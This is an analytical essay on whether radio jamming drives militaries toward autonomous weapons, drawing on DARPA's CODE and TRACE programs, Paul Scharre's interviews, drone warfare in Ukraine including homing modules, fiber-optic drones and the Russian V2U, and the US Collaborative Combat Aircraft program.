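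A military could therefore allow its drones, when out of contact, to attack only what a person had already selected, as LRASM does. They would then have to ignore the mobile targets that made a patrolling drone attractive. Scharre acknowledges that a military accepting such limits could give up a valuable advantage, and adds that few countries disclose their plans. BAE Systems said that its experimental British combat drone, Taranis, would ask a mission commander to verify each target and authorize each simulated shot. The program's manager, Clive Marrison, said a human would always be involved given Britain's past rules of engagement, but added that the rules could change.

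### DARPA's answer, and Russell's worry

Scharre raised the problem with Bradford Tousley, whose DARPA office ran CODE. Tousley expected jamming, but not "everywhere, all the time," and thought that short-range links between aircraft would often survive. He wanted to keep at least a low-data-rate link to a person. The rules of engagement would determine whether that person had to approve every target, and those rules might be looser in a severe war against an equal opponent.

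Jamming need not remove people from the decision altogether. If the jamming is patchy, a drone can find a target, fly to where its link works and ask a person to approve it. But a short-range link between drones reaches a person only if someone is nearby or other drones can relay the message. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people will probably stay close to the front, partly because long-range communications are hard to protect. Keeping a human in the loop may then put that person in danger, which drones were supposed to avoid.

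Tousley thought DARPA's job was to show what was technically possible, not to decide how much freedom the drones should have. Commanders would decide how to use the technology. He was more worried about testing. He said that software that could direct a swarm against the right target could also direct it against the wrong one, and that even millions of simulations might not cover every situation.

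Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wrote a standard textbook on the subject and supports a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, saw programs like CODE as a sign that the United States expected to be able to deploy these weapons. He also objected to Fast Lightweight Autonomy, a DARPA program for small drones that fly quickly through buildings. He feared that someone could eventually release millions of tiny armed drones against a city's population. Scharre replied that Fast Lightweight Autonomy involved no weapons and no search for targets. The same defense would not apply to CODE, which DARPA intended for finding and engaging targets. Tousley and Russell agreed that CODE would create an option for commanders, but Russell thought that creating the option was itself a step toward using it.

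### Recognizing the target

The option is useful only if a drone can recognize what it is attacking. Enemy radars are relatively easy to recognize because they broadcast signals, which is how the Harpy finds them. A parked tank broadcasts nothing, but an aircraft can find one through cloud with synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar pulses sent along the flight path into a picture. The pictures are grainy, and software had historically been much worse than people at identifying objects in them.

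CODE's designers hoped to compensate by having several drones look at a target from different angles and with different sensors. Suppose one drone mistakes a decoy for a real launcher one time in ten. If the errors were independent, three drones would all be wrong only one time in a thousand. But a well-made decoy looks convincing from every side, so the errors would not be independent and the improvement could be much smaller.

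Another DARPA program, Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments (TRACE), tried to make recognition software produce fewer false alarms and run on a computer small enough for an aircraft. Scharre thought deep learning, in which neural networks learn from large numbers of examples, had made this goal more realistic. In 2015, a Microsoft network made errors on 4.94 percent of a standard set of images, compared with an estimated 5.1 percent for people. A few months later, Microsoft reduced its error rate to 3.57 percent. The images were mostly ordinary photographs, and no enemy had tried to disguise what was in them.

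Scharre calls TRACE, not CODE, the likely "linchpin" for autonomous weapons. DARPA declined to tell him more about it than was already public. If TRACE succeeded, a drone could attack without human approval whether or not anyone was jamming it. That ability depends on target recognition, and jamming gives a military a reason to use it.

### Reluctance, until a war starts

Scharre also found considerable reluctance in the Pentagon to build combat drones. In the early 2000s, DARPA, the Air Force and the Navy jointly developed a stealthy one, and an experimental version flew in 2004. The Pentagon ended the joint program in 2006, even though defense budgets were booming and thousands of drones were going to Iraq and Afghanistan. The Navy continued for a time, then turned to a drone that would mainly refuel crewed jets. Scharre attributes much of this to a military culture that welcomed robots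 for surveillance and supply but resisted giving them combat jobs. This evidence is dated, since the Air Force now plans to fly combat drones alongside its fighters.

Reluctance to give pilots' jobs to drones is also different from reluctance to let weapons choose targets. Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, said publicly that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than people can react. But he told Scharre he had no objection to a weapon searching an area for a programmed type of target, provided that commanders had accepted the risk to anyone else there. He said to "let the weapon decide" if they were fairly sure that no friendly forces were present.

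Larry Schuette, the director of research at the Office of Naval Research, saw little need for autonomous weapons but doubted that opposition to them would survive a major war. He compared them to unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The US Navy said throughout the 1920s and 1930s that it would never do this. Four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it ordered its commanders to begin. Schuette predicted that Americans would oppose autonomous hunter-killer systems "until we decide we can't live without them," and asked whether the date was December 6 or December 8, the day before the attack or the day after.

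The comparison shows how quickly a country can abandon a restriction on a weapon it already has. It is weaker evidence about delegating decisions to machines, because human crews still chose which ships to sink. It supports Russell's concern about building the option in peacetime. The Navy could carry out its new order at once because it already had submarines, and a military with CODE-like drones might only need to change their software settings. About six years after the book, Scharre repeated the story in an interview with the Carnegie Council as a warning that militaries may not keep to the limits they start with.

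### Jamming and speed

In the book's introduction, Scharre names both jamming and the speed of computers as reasons to take humans out of the loop. A later chapter, "Bot vs. Bot," is subtitled "An Arms Race in Speed." Work's exception for fast-moving events also concerned speed. Work worried that rivals might gain an advantage by letting machines decide, even if the machines decided badly.

In the inequality above, jamming reduces $b$, the capacity of the link, while faster combat reduces $T$, the time available. Kendall, who had served in air defense, told Scharre that machines had a role in making decisions when only "fractions of a second" were available. When $T$ is shorter than the time a person needs to think, even a perfect link doesn't let that person decide in time. A drone hunting parked missile launchers usually has minutes, so a poor link can still keep a person involved. Jamming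 is therefore the more important reason for autonomy in the kind of mission CODE was built for, while speed matters more in missile defense and electronic warfare.

In more recent interviews, Scharre emphasizes speed more. He told 80,000 Hours that an "arms race in speed" could push militaries to automate even if they were uncomfortable with it, much as high-frequency trading had pushed financial firms. He has not abandoned the point about jamming, and in the later Carnegie Council interview, after visiting Ukraine, he described companies there developing autonomy in response to it. He told 80,000 Hours that most drones in that war were still remotely controlled, and that he expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, but not large numbers of them.

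## Whether jamming has since pushed militaries toward autonomous weapons

In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides use drones by the million and constantly jam each other's. The war is the best test so far of the claim that jamming leads militaries to let drones choose their own targets. Both armies have automated the last stretch of many attacks, but a person still picks the target in nearly all of them. The main exception is probably Russia's V2U drone.

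### How heavy the jamming is

Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the nose camera. Early in the war, Russia jammed drones from large trucks. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, reports that jammers shrank during 2023 to personal devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. The British think tank RUSI has called short-range jammers "ubiquitous" on Russian vehicles and positions, according to Unmanned Airspace. David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan write in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) that Ukrainian crews routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes.

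Few published figures isolate the damage done by jamming. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American precision artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, probably from late 2024, gives a two-month figure for Russia's losses to Ukrainian electronic warfare. Excalibur and most Russian long-range drones of that period steered by satellite navigation, so neither figure measures how jamming affects a pilot's radio link.

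Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that only 10 to 20 percent of piloted drones reached their targets. This is the figure usually cited, but it does not separate misses caused by jamming from those caused by pilots' mistakes.

Schwennesen found in *Eyewitness to war* that cheap frequency-hopping radios kept Ukrainian pilots' commands getting through despite jamming, but the drones' video feed, which needs far more data, remained an acute weakness for both sides.

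### Homing on a target that a person has picked

Drone pilots often lose the radio link just before impact. If the target carries a jammer, the jamming power that reaches the drone is 100 times greater at 100 meters than at 1,000. The drone also drops behind trees and buildings that block its radio signal.

Developers have responded with a small onboard computer and camera. The pilot flies the drone toward the target, marks it on the screen and hands over control. The computer tracks the marked object in the video and steers toward it, usually for the final 100 to 1,000 meters, according to DroneXL (2026). The attack continues even if the radio link fails. Simple versions follow a patch of contrast without identifying the object, while more advanced ones are trained to distinguish types of object.

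These drones are semiautonomous by the Pentagon's definition because a person chooses the target, even if jamming after the handover prevents that person from calling off the attack.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use homing in combat. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, has basic homing. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells homing modules for $300 per drone. In June 2026, Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (“Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine”) that pilots still fly the drones by hand until the final approach.

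Bondar estimated in 2025 that homing raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). These figures are consistent, because if each drone succeeds with probability $p$, a unit needs $1/p$ drones per hit on average, which is five to ten without homing and fewer than two with it.

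The same numbers show how cheap homing is. Let $c$ be the price of a drone, and take the middle of each range. The $300 module breaks even when

$$\frac{c + 300}{0.75} = \frac{c}{0.15}$$

which gives $c = 75$. The module pays for itself on any drone that costs more than $75, whether jamming or clumsy piloting caused the misses.

Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that homing strikes remain imprecise and that the best object-detection models small enough for a drone perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Smoke and decoys can fool the models, which also have trouble telling a working vehicle from a wrecked one.

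Manufacturers also claim more autonomy than the evidence supports. Footage of a Russian Lancet drone hitting a Ukrainian naval drone seemed to show the Lancet guiding itself at the end of its flight, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### Flying on a cable

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video. Radio jamming has no effect on this link, and the enemy has no transmission to detect. The pilot sees clear video until impact and can break off the attack at any moment, so a fiber-optic drone gives a person more control under jamming than a radio drone with homing.

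Russia began using fiber-optic drones in 2023, according to 404 Media, and increased production from late 2024. They were especially important in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024 and left in March 2025. The Atlantic Council found that the drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did.

Both armies now use fiber-optic drones on a very large scale. Ukraine's Defense Ministry said its procurement agency delivered 374,000 in 2025 and more than 92 percent of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. That is about 344,000 in under four months, or roughly a million a year. Ukraine planned to buy nine million drones of all kinds in 2026, so perhaps one in nine would be fiber-optic.

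Russia relies more heavily on fiber-optic drones. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (Axe, 2026), an article for Euromaidan Press, reports that most Russian FPV drones now use fiber. In October 2025, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv said the Russians there still flew mostly by radio because they lacked trained pilots, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). By May 2026, a Ukrainian drone operator in the same region put the fiber-optic share of Russian attack drones at 90 percent (Gwara Media, 2026). Both Kharkiv accounts are impressions from individual units rather than counts.

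The fiber-optic cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and leaves less capacity for explosives. Russian drones using it typically reach 10 to 25 kilometers. Some spools are now 50 kilometers long, but that is still too short for a target 100 kilometers away. Fiber has also become expensive. Ukraine's Defense Ministry said prices had risen and fluctuated by a factor of two to six, and 404 Media attributes the higher cost partly to demand from data centers.

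### Better radios, relays and satellites

For longer flights, Ukraine and Russia have both improved the radio link. KSE Institute (2025) lists Ukrainian drones with modems that switch between frequency bands, antennas that concentrate the signal in one direction, and mesh networks, in which each radio relays messages for the others. Axe reports that Russia has mostly moved its heavier attack drones to mesh radios. With any of these, the pilot still flies the drone and chooses its targets.

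In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones, and no infantry in the first wave. People controlled all the machines remotely, and the machines did not communicate with one another. Petraeus and Flanagan write that the brigade lost none of them to jamming because of careful planning and disciplined communications. The attack shows that remote control can still work under heavy jamming, although one well-prepared attack does not show that a brigade could do this every day.

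Satellite links are vulnerable even without enemy interference, because the company that runs them can change the terms. In November 2026, new speed restrictions took effect on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, across Ukrainian-held territory. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that after three days, every mission that relied on it had failed. The affected crews included those flying jet-powered interceptors against Russian drones.

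### Drones that choose their own targets

The best evidence that an autonomous weapon has been fielded concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometers and a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Ukrainian specialists found mobile network modems in recovered drones from June and July 2025. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication, so nobody could have approved or stopped their attacks in flight. The drones also carried a powerful Nvidia computer that reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available neural network for finding objects in images.

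A drone without a modem may not be selecting its own targets, since a cruise missile can also fly to stored coordinates without one. The recognition software makes selection more likely, as does an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. But the V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also infers that the drones recognize one another by markings painted on their wings. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

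Long-range attacks on Kyiv are harder to interpret, because a drone that gets through jamming has not necessarily chosen its own target. Russia struck the city on December 2, 2026, with drones that used autonomous guidance, Kryzhanivska reported three days later. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes the government adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that jamming over Kyiv blocks drones guided by GPS or radio but not these. Some Russian designs can reportedly find and select targets without an operator, but a drone that navigates by landmarks to a building someone has already chosen is closer to a cruise missile.

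New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, with instructions to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their own communications link, searched with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If the claim is true, the testers chose to give up the link, so the trial is weak evidence that jamming forces militaries to do so.

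Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, though officials have discussed relaxing the rule with defense companies. One academic who commented on the test inferred that it had shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. Such a finding would explain why no larger deployment is publicly known, but so would the ban or secrecy.

Companies have advertised swarms for years but delivered less than they advertised. In 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt presented a large drone that would direct ten smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that the company had fielded such a system, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, itself a drone autonomy company, called the state of swarming "overstated".

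### Has Ukraine crossed the threshold?

Petraeus and Flanagan write that drones in Ukraine are already crossing the threshold of autonomy. They count a drone as autonomous once its onboard program takes over because the operator's signal is jammed, even if the operator later regains control. That definition includes drones that home in on a target a pilot has picked. They report thousands of drones with AI-assisted targeting among millions of remotely controlled ones, which suggests a share well under one percent. They say drones that adapt and choose their own actions from launch exist only in "fledgling form."

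Analysts who examine who selects the target mostly find that a person does. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that human operators keep control of lethal decisions. The Decoder cites a CSIS finding that no AI system in use on the Ukrainian side handles the whole process from finding a target to striking it. Steckler makes the broader claim that all unmanned systems in the war still need at least one human pilot. That conflicts with Bondar's account of the V2U, and her account deserves more weight on this point because it is based on drones that specialists took apart.

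Much of this disagreement is about definitions and forecasts. Petraeus and Flanagan expect formations of autonomous machines to keep operating when jamming cuts off whole sectors, and they predict that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Drones in the war have so far finished attacks without a link, as they describe, but there is little evidence to test that prediction because almost nobody has fought without human target selection.

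### American drones that fly with fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is closer to what DARPA imagined for CODE. People will give the drones tasks, such as patrolling an area, and mission software will turn those tasks into routes, formations and use of sensors. This software is separate from the software that keeps the aircraft stable, and the Air Force set a common standard for it so that suppliers could be changed without redesigning the aircraft. The Air Force has used RTX's software on General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A.

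Officials have promised that people will remain in charge of lethal force. In May 2024, after riding in an F-16 under AI control, Frank Kendall, by then secretary of the Air Force, said there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. Small Wars Journal describes the program as adding autonomy in sensing and coordination while leaving the final decision to use force with a human. That requires a human in the loop, whereas Kendall's wording would also allow a human on the loop, who supervises the weapon and can step in but doesn't make each decision to fire.

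Flying near a fighter helps a drone resist jamming because the link to the pilot can be short. A February 2026 exercise with General Atomics' Avenger instead used a data link through low-orbit satellites. This also shortens the link, since these satellites are tens of times closer than the ones that relayed signals for the Predator. Both arrangements keep a person in contact with the drone. If both links fail, keeping a promise of human approval would mean limiting the drone to targets already selected, as with LRASM.

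### Jamming compared with other reasons for autonomy

Jamming is one of several reasons to automate a weapon, and they often point the same way. They do lead to different expectations:

| Reason | What would suggest that it matters most |
|---|---|
| Jamming | Automation grows where jamming is worst and shrinks when a better link arrives |
| Speed | Militaries automate even over a perfect link, mainly to stop missiles and drones |
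| Shortage of pilots | One person runs many drones, including where nobody is jamming |
| Cost | Automation spreads wherever it saves more in drones than it costs |
| Competition | Programs follow a rival's progress more than any need at the front |

Speed matters in air defense. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire by itself.

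The other reasons for autonomy are hard to separate from jamming when it comes to homing. A $300 module defeats jamming near the target, but it also saves drones and makes a poorly trained pilot more effective. The shortage of Russian fiber-optic pilots near Kharkiv showed that training is a constraint, and Bondar reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030. Competition shows most clearly in the arguments of people like Petraeus and Flanagan, who want the United States to develop concepts for autonomous warfare before China and Russia do.

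Comparing fiber-optic drones with radio drones would show more clearly whether jamming drives the adoption of homing. Jamming can't disrupt fiber-optic control, so units that pay to add homing to those drones must have another reason. If homing spreads only on radio drones, jamming is probably the cause. Nobody appears to have published a count of homing drones by control type. Counts from heavily and lightly jammed sectors would also help, provided the pilots were equally skilled.

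The one sudden loss of communications that affected mainly one side came on February 1, 2026, when SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine. This quickly weakened Russian attacks on distant supply routes. According to ISW, Russian forces looked for alternatives to Starlink and were already using mesh networks for long-range drones. They were trying to restore the link, whereas the V2U's developers had stopped fitting a modem a few months earlier. Jamming is the most likely reason for that choice, but not the only possible one. The modem depended on mobile networks in a country at war with Russia, so it could easily lose its connection even without jamming, and removing it also saves weight and money.
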